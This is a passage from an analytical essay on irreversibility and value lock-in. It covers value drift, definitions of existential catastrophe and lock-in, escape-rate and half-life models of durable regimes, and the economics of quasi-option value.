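Pr(they meet a good reason to leave) × Pr(they want to leave | they meet it) × Pr(they succeed | they try).

Suppose everyone who tries succeeds. In a world that became content through open debate, people have a 50 percent chance of encountering the reason to change and a 20 percent chance of being persuaded if they do. In a world that censors books, the chances are 20 percent and 50 percent, so each world has a 10 percent chance of changing. If someone makes sure that everybody encounters the reason, the chance of changing rises to 20 percent in the debating world and 50 percent in the censored one. In the altered world, it stays at zero.

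The three views therefore judge several versions of the contented world differently:

| Why people don't want the alternative | Ability view | Forecast view | History view |
|---|---|---|---|
| They debated it openly and rejected it | Not lost | Lost in effect | Not lost |
| An earlier government hid it, though anyone can now look it up | Not lost | Lost in effect | Lost |
| People who wanted it had fewer children | Not lost | Lost in effect | Lost, although nobody's mind changed |
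| Designers made the wish impossible | Not lost on the simple reading, lost on Lehrer's | Lost | Lost |

A better test than any of these may be whether people would still come to want the alternative if they met a good reason for it, and could then carry it out. On this test, the capacity to reconsider is one of a party's means, which explains why the altered population has lost something that people who debated and decided have kept. It also explains why the abolition of slavery isn't a worrying case, since people who reject slavery can still listen to an argument for it and say what is wrong with it. The test's weakness is that people with different values will disagree about which reasons are good.

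### Our own values came from drift

Anyone who worries about changes in future values has to consider how we got our own. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, points out that people value very different things from their fish ancestors, and that human values have shifted significantly even in the last few centuries. This suggests an objection from symmetry:

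1. Our ancestors would have deplored many of the values we now hold.
2. We don't think they should have prevented us from holding them.
3. We stand to our descendants as our ancestors stood to us.
4. So the fact that we would deplore our descendants' values is no reason to prevent them.

Preventing values from changing would also make one set of values permanent, which is what people who worry about lock-in want to avoid. If the rulers of 1700 could have made their values permanent, slavery might still be legal.

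The economist Robin Hanson, in *Old Folks See Culture Change*, lists some of the shifts he has lived through, including a decline in religion, patriotism and militarism, much greater acceptance of homosexuality, and higher expectations of how much attention parents will give their children. He notes that people can often repair damage to their memories or beliefs, but that if their deepest values change, they won't want to change them back. Communities don't guard against this as individuals do, and they copy new values from prestigious people without anyone directing the process.

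Hanson adds that these changes came without new arguments, since people now justify them with arguments he knew long ago, when people rejected them. That is a fair warning against assuming that all change is progress, but people can learn from experience without hearing a new argument. If someone drops a prejudice after working beside a gay colleague for five years, Elster would count that as learning rather than adaptation.

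Hanson rejects the third premise because he thinks drift used to be safer, so he doesn't infer that drift is harmless from the fact that it produced us. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he reasons that there were once many separate cultures, and famine and war eliminated the ones that worked badly. Now there are far fewer cultures and selection between them is much weaker, so a harmful change can spread unchecked. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he has come to see the culture he loves as broken, and feels "betrayed and adrift".

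If Hanson is right about selection, modern drift may be more dangerous to a society's survival, but that doesn't show it is morally worse. Societies with slaves survived and spread for thousands of years, so selection was a poor guide to whether they were just.

MacAskill offers a different reason to doubt the third premise. Rulers in the past died, couldn't choose the values of the next generation and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Future technology may remove all three limits. Our ancestors' influence left us able to change our minds, but our influence might not leave our descendants able to change theirs. Someone who doesn't object to values changing can therefore still oppose anything that would end such change. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that committing forever to today's best guesses could lock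 in some errors that we can't yet see.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it has a drawback that MacAskill acknowledges. A society that leaves its values open might one day turn fascist, and a democrat may think that risk reckless, as a fascist could think it reckless to risk democracy. Everyone who is confident in their own values therefore has a reason to make them permanent, which is partly why MacAskill thinks somebody will try.

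Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* takes this kind of distrust to its logical conclusion. If I can't trust the future to anyone whose values differ slightly from mine, I can't trust other people, or even myself next year, since reading a book or falling in love may change my values a little. I could trust only the person I am now. Carlsmith presents this as a reason to question the argument's assumptions, especially the idea that small differences in values ruin everything. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* gives a more practical reason for calm, which is that people mostly keep the peace through norms and laws rather than by sharing all their values.

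Leaving values alone isn't a neutral policy either. Carlsmith argues that if we decline to influence our descendants, their values will come from other people and from unplanned forces such as natural selection and accident. Other people have no better claim to shape those values than we do, and nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. Parents face a similar problem, and they can't avoid it by waiting to find out what a small child really values, because the child has no settled values yet. Carlsmith still thinks that civilization needs to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about how to shape the future.

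### Whose values should judge

Judging whether a change of values was a loss requires values. Greaves notes that people with different values will either disagree about which events are existential catastrophes, or agree about that and disagree about how bad those events are. She doesn't think either arrangement clearly makes discussion easier. The second arrangement is better for irreversibility, because whether people can undo a change is separate from whether it was good. But people still need values to choose which losses to prevent, and there are three obvious candidates for those values.

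| Whose values | Abolition of slavery | A population designed to be content |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier people's | A loss to slaveholders, a gain to the people they enslaved | A loss to those who opposed the design, a gain to the designers |
| Later people's | A gain | A gain |
| Those both would reach on reflection | Probably a gain | Unclear, since the later people can't reconsider |

An era doesn't have a single set of values, so anyone who appeals to earlier people's values has to say whose they were. The values of an average person of 1700 may seem to count against abolition, but we usually leave out the enslaved when we picture that person. The surviving books also mostly record the opinions of those who were free to write them.

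Later people approve of abolition, but they would approve of almost any change that succeeded, just as the designed population approves of its design and the vampires approve of being vampires. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that our approval of modern values is weak evidence of progress, because it is trivial that values have moved toward modern ones over time. They add that if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War, people today might be just as pleased with quite different values.

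Our current values didn't come from reasons alone either. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership under pressure from Britain. They also cite the Mormon church, which faced years of pressure from the US government before its president reported a divine revelation in 1890 and the church ended polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. On the history view, the options people gave up in changes like these might count as lost, because force played a part.

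How someone's values changed should not alone decide whether the options they no longer want count as lost. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him with a dart that permanently makes him kind, a change he would never have consented to. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may fire. If someone had stopped a slave raid in the same way, the raiders would have lost their old wishes through manipulation, but few people would want those wishes restored. Carlsmith limits the permission to people whose values lead them to attack others, so it wouldn't cover altering someone who peacefully collects paperclips.

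The remaining candidate is what earlier and later people would both accept after thinking carefully with better information. This works fairly well for slavery. Some of its defenders relied on false claims about enslaved people, which better information would correct. But a slaveholder who cared only about his own wealth could know every fact and still want to keep his slaves. People who reflect will reliably reject slavery only if they take other people's interests seriously, and not all of them will.

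Wider agreement is less certain. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the claim that most people's values would converge on reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot. The walkers must still be close together after ten meters, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. People today may agree as much as they do only because they haven't yet reflected very far.

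MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", in which people in a safe and stable world debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. In a passage of his book *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says this could be worth "many centuries". *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that he presumes to act as humanity's legislator without consent from the living or the unborn. It adds that preserving many values to avoid early lock-in isn't the same as accepting that people will always disagree deeply about morality. If the disagreement is permanent, a long reflection has no natural end, and someone would have to decide when to stop.

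Westeren suggests a way to protect future people without first settling what is good. He argues that we can identify the kinds of options they will need to run their own lives, even if we can't predict what they will value. Slavery takes those options away from the enslaved, so making slavery harder to restore protects more choices than it removes, whatever slaveholders would have concluded on reflection. The altered population's condition would fail the same test, because its members could never decide to live differently. This standard isn't neutral either, since it gives weight to people's control over their own lives, which people in the contented world may no longer care about.

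## Degrees: how much, how long, how costly and how likely

Few losses are wholly reversible or wholly irreversible. Suppose a tanker spills oil along 100 kilometers of coast. Crews can clean 90 kilometers at $2 million each, with an 80 percent chance of finishing before winter, and the other 10 will stay oily for thirty years. Someone who asks how irreversible the spill is could get any of these figures as an answer, because irreversibility has at least four scales:

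- Share: how much of the loss stays after people have done what they can.
- Duration: how long the loss lasts.
- Revocation cost: what it would take in effort, money or other losses to undo it.
- Probability of return: how likely it is that what was lost comes back.

A loss can be high on one scale and low on another. A fire that burns a family photograph causes a small but permanent loss, while a strike that closes every school in a country causes a large one that may end within weeks.

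Verbruggen places the degrees on a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A city that rents its buses by the month is flexible. If it digs a metro, its transport becomes rigid, because moving the tunnels would be very expensive. If it lets developers build towers on the only land where a railway could run, it has more or less precluded a railway. In this strict sense, extinction may be the only one of the five test cases that is irreversible. The collapse and the tyranny would lie between rigidity and preclusion.

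Verbruggen also lists several variables that determine reversibility, including how long the impacts last and how much it costs to revoke them. Placing outcomes on a single scale therefore requires a rule for combining these variables. For example, it isn't obvious whether a loss that would last a thousand years but is cheap to undo is more or less reversible than one that will end in ten years but that no amount of money can shorten.

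### The last part costs most

Eckerström Liedholm (2019), in *Persistence and reversibility*, considers how to undo projects meant to help wild animals if they turn out badly. In his main example, people dam a river to create wetland and later regret it. Removing the dam is easy and drains 95 percent of the flooded land. The remaining 5 percent lies too low to drain unless someone digs canals with heavy machinery. If digging them isn't worth the money, he would call the dam 95 percent reversible.

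His general definition takes reversibility to be the share *r* of the effect that people should undo, which is the *r* that maximizes

*r* × *V* − *C*(*r*) × *k*.

Here *V* is the value of a complete reversal, *C*(*r*) is the cost of reversing a share *r*, and *k* is the good each unit of money would do in its best other use. Suppose *V* is 100 and *k* is 1. If removing the dam costs 10 and the canals cost another 40, stopping at 95 percent gives 95 − 10 = 85, while reversing everything gives 100 − 50 = 50.

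Under this definition, the dam can become less reversible even if nothing about the river changes. If someone discovers a project that does ten times as much good with the same money, *k* rises to 10, and even removing the dam is no longer worthwhile, because 95 − 100 is negative. The dam is then 0 percent reversible. The formula measures how much people ought to reverse, which is useful for planning but different from how much they can reverse.

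Reversal gets harder as it nears completion, and this doesn't depend on the formula. In a talk called *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm compares reversal to cleaning up spilled flour. Most of it comes off the floor easily, but nobody will ever find the last particle. The chance of a 100 percent reversal is therefore a poor measure of reversibility, because it is almost zero even for a trivial accident. Similarly, a civilization that rebuilt after a collapse might regain most of its medicine and industry within centuries, but no amount of work would bring back every unrecorded language.

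Revocation cost also changes with time, so Verbruggen measures it by date. Eckerström Liedholm mentions crops engineered to photosynthesize more efficiently. If the new gene spread to one wild species, people might be able to remove it with a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads itself through a population. If that species then crossed with related species, people would have to remove the gene from those too.

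Eckerström Liedholm suggests measuring how much of a change people have reversed by treating the world as a point in a space with one axis for every variable. A reversal succeeds to the extent that it shortens the distance between the actual world and the world in which nobody acted. He includes every variable because picking a few seems arbitrary. But the distance also depends on the units. If a collapse kills 7 billion people and wipes out 5,000 languages, the deaths account for most of the distance when we count people one by one, but the languages do when we count people in billions. Any measure of the share lost therefore needs weights, which come from what people care about.

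### How long a loss lasts

Eckerström Liedholm defines persistence as how long the effects of an action can be expected to last, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If people plant a forest where one would have grown by itself 25 years later, the effect lasts 25 years, however old the trees become. Likewise, if a world tyranny arises 200 years before a nearly identical one would have arisen without it, its effect lasts 200 years.

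He doesn't count a condition as persistent if someone has to keep renewing it, such as a bird feeder that a person refills every month. That makes sense for comparing the cost of projects, but it works badly for regimes. Under his definition, a tyranny that polices its subjects every day for 5,000 years would be a series of brief effects, though the distinction would make no difference to its subjects.

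Some losses don't begin to reverse when their cause stops. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), Greenland's lost ice would take much longer to return than it is taking to melt, and it would return only if the world became cooler than it was before industrialization. A recovery time such as "thousands of years" is therefore misleading unless it is given with the condition that must hold throughout those years.

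For conditions that might end at any time, the simplest model uses a constant escape rate *h*, the chance per century that the condition ends. The chance that it lasts at least *n* centuries is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

The half-life is the time by which the condition has an even chance of having ended. If *h* is 1 percent per century, as in the enforced tyranny, the half-life is about 6,900 years, because 0.99 to the 69th power is about one half. If *h* is 0.01 percent, the half-life is about 693,000 years, more than twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The regime could fall well before or after its half-life. At a 1 percent rate, it has about a 10 percent chance of falling within 1,000 years and a 37 percent chance of surviving for more than 10,000.

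Humanity may also die out before it escapes. Suppose each century brings an escape with probability *h*, extinction with probability *x*, or neither. The chance of ever escaping is the chance of doing so in the first century, plus the chance that nothing happens in the first and people escape in the second, and so on:

*h* + (1 − *h* − *x*)*h* + (1 − *h* − *x*)²*h* + ... = *h*/(*h* + *x*).

Eckerström Liedholm cites a 2008 survey that put the risk of human extinction within a century as high as 19 percent, and also considers a risk of about 2 percent in case the survey's estimate is ten times too high. A tyranny might be safer or more dangerous than the present world, but the two figures show how much the competing risk of extinction matters.

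| Escape rate per century | Half-life without extinction | Chance of ever escaping if *x* is 2 percent | Chance of ever escaping if *x* is 19 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 660 years | 83 percent | 34 percent |
| 1 percent | 6,900 years | 33 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 693,000 years | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |

A regime that is likely to end sooner may be less likely to end in escape. If the chance of escape is 1 percent per century, raising the extinction risk from 2 to 19 percent per century cuts the regime's average length from about 3,300 years to 500. It also cuts the chance that the regime ends in escape from one in three to one in twenty.

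### Why a constant rate is a strong assumption

A constant rate means that a regime in its 5,000th year is as likely to fall in the next century as it was in its first. Eckerström Liedholm defends this as a default because someone who knows only the average duration should choose the probability distribution that assumes least, which is the one with a constant rate. But people often know more than the average duration, and small departures from a constant rate have very large effects.

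The rate may fall because rulers use their time in power to extend it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and then those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and concludes that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to hold power permanently.

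Suppose the leaders have a 90 percent chance of surviving each of these stages. Their chance of ruling through ten stages, or 10,230 years, is 35 percent. With a constant 10 percent risk every decade, it would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Now suppose they also halve the risk at each stage, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. Leaving extinction aside, the regime then has about an 81 percent chance of never falling, compared with zero under any constant rate, however low.

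The rate may also rise. A dictatorship funded by one oil field could be safe for 200 years and then collapse when the oil runs out, so an estimate of its lifespan based on those years would be far too long.

History is an uncertain guide to the rate. Every past regime has ended or changed a great deal, but MacAskill points out that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles into one slot. The comparison shows only that long periods of change can end, so anyone who expects history to settle has to explain what would slow it down, as friction slows the ball. One of MacAskill's candidates is technology that makes territory much easier to defend than to conquer, so that wars no longer remove governments.

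Even if the escape rate is constant, people may not know what it is. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to have an escape rate of 10 percent or 0.01 percent per century. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is almost 50 percent, because it will very probably last that long if it has the lower rate. Calculating from the average rate of about 5 percent would give a chance of only 0.6 percent. If the regime survives its first 1,000 years, the probability that it has the lower rate rises from 50 to 74 percent. An observer's estimate of the escape rate therefore falls as the regime survives, even though the true rate stays the same.

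### Definitions of lock-in

Most people use "lock-in" to mean a very low escape rate, so one might define the term by duration alone. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, applies it to a feature of the world that becomes stable for "centuries, millenia, or longer". The post describes this definition as a bit vague and says MacAskill's idea of persistent path-dependence may be more precise.

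A definition based on stability has to specify how much something can change and still count as the same. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Better Futures* series that a pleasant and varied society lasting thousands of years would count as locked in if we described it coarsely enough. An endless cycle of booms and busts would not count if we described it too finely, since nothing about it stays the same for long.

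He also objects that an event can settle the distant future without producing anything stable. Suppose one of two rival superpowers becomes dominant, and its system of government later changes beyond recognition. The victory could still affect how good the future is, because the later governments would have developed from a different starting point.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in by predictability, for any feature of the world as well as for values. A feature becomes locked in when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls substantially. MacAskill thinks this makes lock-in simply a large amount of path-dependence. He cares about effects that meet three conditions: history could easily have gone differently, the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and they predictably change the expected value of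 the future.

| Case | Long stability | Large fall in long-run uncertainty | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always need to eat | Yes | No, because nobody was unsure | No |
| A coin toss decides which side of the road everyone drives on forever | Yes | Yes | No, because neither side is better |
| A superpower wins, but its government keeps changing | No | Yes, if the victory shapes what comes later | Yes, if it makes the future predictably better or worse |
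| Slavery ends and never returns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The abolition of slavery counts as lock-in under all three definitions, so none of them requires lock-in to be bad. They also don't specify how much persistence lock-in requires. MacAskill acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path-dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

### Loss of expected value

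MacAskill's third condition brings in expected value, which Greaves uses to define existential catastrophe. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event under consideration, and *X* the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* given *C*] > *α* × (E[*V*] − E[*V* given *X*]).

The event must destroy more than a fraction *α* of the expected value that extinction would destroy, where *α* is again 50 or 90 percent.

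This rule can classify regimes that people have a 1, 10 or 40 percent chance of ever escaping. Suppose the expected value of the future is 1,000 in the open world, 5 under a regime that never ends, and 0 after extinction. For simplicity, assume that a successful escape restores the full 1,000. If *α* is 90 percent, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the chance of escape is below about 9.5 percent, so only the regime with a 1 percent chance qualifies. If *α* is 50 percent, all three regimes qualify.

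If another civilization might replace ours, using extinction as the benchmark makes surprisingly small losses count as existential catastrophes. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. Together, these estimates make the chance of a replacement about 75 percent. If a replacement would be as good as human civilization on average, extinction lowers the expected value only from 1,000 to 750. With *α* at 50 percent, any event that lowers expected value by more than 125 counts as an existential catastrophe, including a regime that makes the future just 15 percent worse. Greaves expects that people who doubt extinction would be enormously bad will need a different benchmark,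 but leaves open what it should be.

Her definition combines the size of a loss, its duration and the chance of recovery, but a loss can exceed the threshold through size alone. She illustrates this with a sadist who fills the 21st century with tortured people, after which life returns to normal. If the future is worth 1,000 in total, of which 10 falls before 2200, and the torture subtracts 950, the world loses 95 percent of its expected value. Everything from 2200 onward is still as good as it would have been.

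Greaves suggests that one might add a permanence condition to exclude such cases, since the catastrophes that worry people in practice are not brief. To exclude the sadist, the condition must require that a large fraction of the value still to come is missing at every later date. Taken strictly, this excludes too much. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, and a tyranny takes up the first 900,000, nothing is missing from the last 100,000, so the loss doesn't count as permanent. One could require the loss to last for most of humanity's future, but then someone has to decide how much counts as most. Greaves describes the general choice as a trade-off, because extra conditions make a definition more informative but less simple and less widely applicable.

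### Whose probabilities

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, which may describe either someone's evidence or the world itself. The two differ in Greaves's case of the secret lock-in, where only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that its rule is permanent.

Suppose the public's evidence supports a 60 percent chance of overthrowing the regime. Using the same values as before, the takeover lowers the public's expected value from 1,000 to 602, a loss of about 40 percent, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds. If people later discover the truth, it falls from 602 to 5, a loss of 99 percent. Measured by changes in the public's expectations, then, the discovery was a catastrophe and the takeover wasn't. Greaves thinks this is the wrong way round, because the discovery only informs people of a disaster that has already happened. Definitions of lock-in based on predictability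 have the same problem, since a discovery can remove uncertainty without changing what will happen.

Greaves prefers to keep the evidence but ask what would happen if the event occurred, a method called counterfactual imaging. Conditioning a probability on an event instead treats the event as news, like reading a falling barometer as evidence of a storm. Imaging is like pushing the needle down with a finger, which doesn't cause a storm. Finding out about the lock-in would not make the regime any stronger, so under imaging the public's expected value stays at 602 and the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

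The answer then depends heavily on how people describe the takeover. It is 5 if we ask what would follow if "a permanent dictatorship" took over, but it may be 602 if we ask about "a dictatorship", because the public can't tell from its evidence whether the dictatorship is permanent.

The other solution is to use objective chances. The chance of overthrow was close to zero from the moment of the takeover, whatever anyone believed, so the loss occurred then and the discovery didn't add to it. Greaves means chances at an ordinary level of description, as when people give a coin an even chance of landing heads, or when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances of fundamental physics wouldn't work here, because if physics is deterministic, the regime's fall already has a chance of 0 or 1.

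There are many such levels, however, and the chance can differ between them. A political scientist might give a dictator a 1 percent chance of losing power this decade, while a doctor who has seen the dictator's brain scan says 40 percent. Greaves leans toward evidence and imaging because the many levels complicate objective chances, but she thinks others could reasonably disagree.

The distinction also affects how the chance of escape changes over time. "A 1 percent chance of escape this century" might mean that a regime has a 1 percent chance of falling in every century. People who fail can then try again with the same odds, and over 6,900 years they have an even chance of success. The same figure for this century might instead mean that observers are 99 percent sure the regime is unbreakable and 1 percent sure it will fall at the first serious revolt. If that revolt fails, later ones have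 no chance. Half-lives make sense only for the first kind of regime.

### One score or a profile

Expected loss and discounted reachability each reduce irreversibility to a single score. This makes outcomes easy to rank, but very different situations can get the same score. Suppose one disaster is certain to destroy half the future's value permanently, and another has an even chance of destroying all of it and an even chance of leading to a full recovery. Both have an expected loss of 50 percent. After the second, people can do a great deal of good by improving the odds of recovery, whereas after the first they can only make the best of what remains.

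A profile reports the four scales separately. The profile below uses the invented rates from the five-state model, which are a 30 percent chance of return per century from the collapse and a 1 percent chance from either the tyranny or the contented world, whose people rarely try to leave. For the abolition of slavery, "return" means that slavery comes back.

| Case | What stays lost after a return | Half-life | Revocation cost | Chance of return within 1,000 years |
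|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everything | None | Nobody is left to pay it | About 0 |
| Collapse | Unrecorded works and languages, and billions of lives | 190 years | Generations of labor | 97 percent |
| Enforced tyranny | The lives it ruined or ended | 6,900 years | Perhaps a war | 10 percent |
| Contented world | Little | 6,900 years | Small | 10 percent |
| Abolition of slavery | Little | Unknown, probably long | Small for governments, terrible for the enslaved | Very small |

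The tyranny and the contented world match in duration and probability, so only the other columns distinguish them. The profile also lets us rank some outcomes without weighting the scales. On every scale, extinction is at least as bad as the tyranny, which is at least as bad as the contented world. The collapse and the contented world can't be ranked this way, because recovery from the collapse is faster and more likely but costs more and leaves more unrecovered. Ranking them requires deciding how much each scale matters.

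Four numbers are still a simplification, because each depends on the others. A more complete description would be the function *p*(*s*, *T*, *c*), the chance of recovering at least a share *s* of what was lost, within time *T*, at a cost of no more than *c*. For the collapse, the chance of recovering industry is 30 percent within one century, 83 percent within five and 97 percent within ten. Reporting only the 97 percent hides the choice of a ten-century limit, and the working template is meant to make such choices visible.

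A profile seems better for describing an outcome, and a score for choosing between two plans once people have agreed on the weights. Verbruggen similarly concludes that cost-benefit analysis, which turns everything into money, is useful for simpler decisions but fails for the most complex ones, where the important trade-offs are not monetary.

### Whether a cut-off can be more than a convention

If freak physical events count, every outcome has some chance of return, so the most natural dividing line, a chance of exactly zero, would classify nothing as irreversible. Another possible line depends on how the escape rate changes over time. Leaving extinction aside, a condition with a constant escape rate is certain to end eventually, while one whose rate falls fast enough may never end. This is a difference in kind, but nobody could observe it, because two regimes could have identical escape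 rates for 10,000 years and differ only afterward. For anyone alive during those years, they would be equally hard to escape.

A more practical line lies where the escape rate, *h*, equals the extinction rate, *x*. Humanity will probably escape before it dies out if *h* is greater than *x*, and probably won't if *h* is smaller. Facts about the world determine where this line falls, but it moves whenever the risk of extinction changes, so a treaty that made nuclear war less likely could turn an irreversible tyranny into a reversible one without weakening the regime. Using this line also makes sense only if an even chance of escape is the right standard, and someone choosing between a mild loss and a dreadful one might reasonably want better odds.

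Any cut-off for "irreversible" is partly a convention, but some choices are better than others. Doctors often define a fever as a temperature of 38 °C or more, although nothing special happens between 37.9 and 38.0. The number is useful because it is near the range where illness becomes likely, and because doctors know their colleagues use it too. It wouldn't work for dogs, which are usually warmer than that when healthy. A cut-off for irreversibility also has to suit its purpose, so a century may be right for a fishery but far too short for a world government.

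Greaves accepts some vagueness in *α* because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. That is reasonable for a general definition, but two people who apply it to the same regime need to know which value of *α* the other is using. If one uses 50 percent and the other 90, they may agree that the regime has a 20 percent chance of falling and still disagree about whether its rise was an existential catastrophe.

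## What the definition changes in the case for keeping options open

People usually need a cut-off for "irreversible" because they have a decision to make. Suppose the world's governments are considering a charter for a permanent world government. The charter has a 60 percent chance of making the future better by 100 units of value and a 40 percent chance of making it worse by 100. The governments can adopt it now, or try it in one region for fifty years, find out whether it is good or bad, and then decide. Waiting would make the future worse by 10 units, because disputes that a world government might settle would continue in the meantime. These numbers are invented, and at first we will assume that nobody can ever repeal the charter.

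Adopting the charter now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average. Governments that wait will adopt it only if it turns out to be good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Adopting now is better than never adopting, which is worth 0, but waiting is worth 30 more than adopting now. That difference of 30 is the quasi-option value.

### The extra cost of an irreversible commitment

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an irreversible project can lower the project's expected net benefits. As Sunstein describes Arrow and Fisher's example, the authorities must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. Loggers can still clear the forest later, but nobody can practically restore a cleared forest, so clearing it now also destroys the chance to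 use what people learn about its value. Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year.

Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value: people are uncertain about costs and benefits, they expect to learn more with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. In the charter example, waiting loses its advantage if any of these is missing. If everyone already knew the charter was good, waiting would only waste 10 units. If the governments could learn nothing from the trial, they would adopt the charter anyway, fifty years late, for an average of 10. And if they could repeal a bad charter at once and without loss, adopting it now would be worth 60.

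The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting is also better than committing to preservation forever if development might turn out to be the better choice. A treaty permanently banning world government would therefore also have the disadvantage of ruling out an option that might turn out to be better.

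Learning raises the value of waiting from 10 units to 50, so it is worth 40 units to governments that wait. They should therefore adopt the charter now only if they would lose more than 40 units by delaying. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the same rule for businesses, which should invest only when deferring a project would cost more than the value of the information gained by waiting. Economists use "option value" for several related amounts. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes the quasi-option value of environmental economics from the option value that financial economists use.

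A real trial could also give the wrong result. If it gives the correct result with probability *a*, whether the charter is good or bad, waiting is worth 100*a* − 50, which exceeds 20 only if the trial is correct more than 70 percent of the time. Fifty peaceful years under a charter in one small region might not be such reliable evidence of how the whole world would fare under it for thousands of years.

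Few studies have measured how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth more than 75 percent of the average amount people would pay for the improvements. The survey had only 158 respondents, and neither study examined decisions on the scale of a civilization.

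Three literatures on irreversibility in economics developed independently. Arrow and Fisher's result belongs to the one about the opportunities people give up when they make an irreversible investment. The second is about systems with more than one stable state. A lake that turned murky when farmers used too much fertilizer, for example, may stay murky until they use far less than they did before it changed. The third is about how early choices constrain later ones, as when a country keeps an awkward railway gauge because all its trains fit it. The second and third literatures can help people estimate how hard it would be to repeal the charter, and Arrow and Fisher's approach can then help them decide whether to sign it.

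### When learning is a reason to commit more

The charter is an all-or-nothing choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that someone who would delay such a choice when expecting to learn a little would also delay it when expecting to learn more. But people can make many commitments by degrees. In Epstein's example, a planner can pave any share of a region's farmland now and pave more later, but can't turn a highway back into a farm.

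Suppose that next year an acre will be worth either 8 more as farmland than as road or 4 less, with equal probability. If the planner learns nothing by then, leaving the acre unpaved today is worth (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If the planner learns which use is worth more, leaving it unpaved today is worth (8 + 0)/2 = 4, because the planner will pave the acre if farmland turns out to be worth less. Better information therefore gives the planner a reason to leave more land unpaved today.

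Epstein's general condition uses a function *J*(*x*, *b*), the best result the planner can expect after leaving an amount *x* uncommitted and then coming to hold beliefs *b*. The condition concerns how the marginal value of *x*, the amount that one more unit of *x* adds to *J*, varies with *b*. If the marginal value is a convex function of *b*, its average over the beliefs the planner might come to hold is at least as high as its value at the average belief, so better information leads the planner to keep at least as much uncommitted. If it is concave, better information leads the planner to commit at least as much as before. If it is neither, better information can lead the planner to commit either more or less.

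In the farmland case, the extra acre adds the larger of zero and its expected advantage as farmland, so the function is convex. The condition fails in Epstein's example of a person who spreads spending over three periods. Spending is irreversible, and the person will learn something about the return on second-period savings before deciding how much to save in that period. Better information should make them better off later, so they may spend more now. In Epstein's model, they do so when α, a parameter that measures how much they dislike both risk and uneven spending, is above 1. If α is below 1, they save more, and if it is exactly 1, the information makes no difference.

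Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a similar limit for goods that may cause damage later, such as fuels that emit greenhouse gases. In their model, the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice risk aversion. For Epstein's saver, this also means α must be below 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think that real exceptions are rare. They note that Epstein's condition guarantees the result but isn't necessary for it. Their simulations suggest that the saver is an exception because savers are reluctant to shift spending between periods, not because they are averse to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler condition: the result holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more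 flexibility.

Narain and colleagues reconsider another apparent exception, a firm that has to order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterward. The firm can produce the widest range of output by ordering few machines if workers can easily replace them, and by ordering many if workers can't. So the choice that keeps more options open is sometimes the larger investment.

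For a civilization, the exception matters mainly for resources that people use up gradually. A generation that expects its descendants to get far more energy from each tonne of coal might reasonably leave them less coal. The exception gives no reason to hurry an all-or-nothing decision like the charter.

### If people can repeal a bad charter

Now suppose people can repeal a bad charter, so that they bear only a cost *c* instead of losing 100. This is its revocation cost, and it has to include the harm done before the repeal takes effect. Adopting now is then worth

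60 − 0.4*c*,

which is more than the 50 from waiting if *c* is below 25. If repeal costs 10, adopting now is worth 56, and if it costs 60, only 36.

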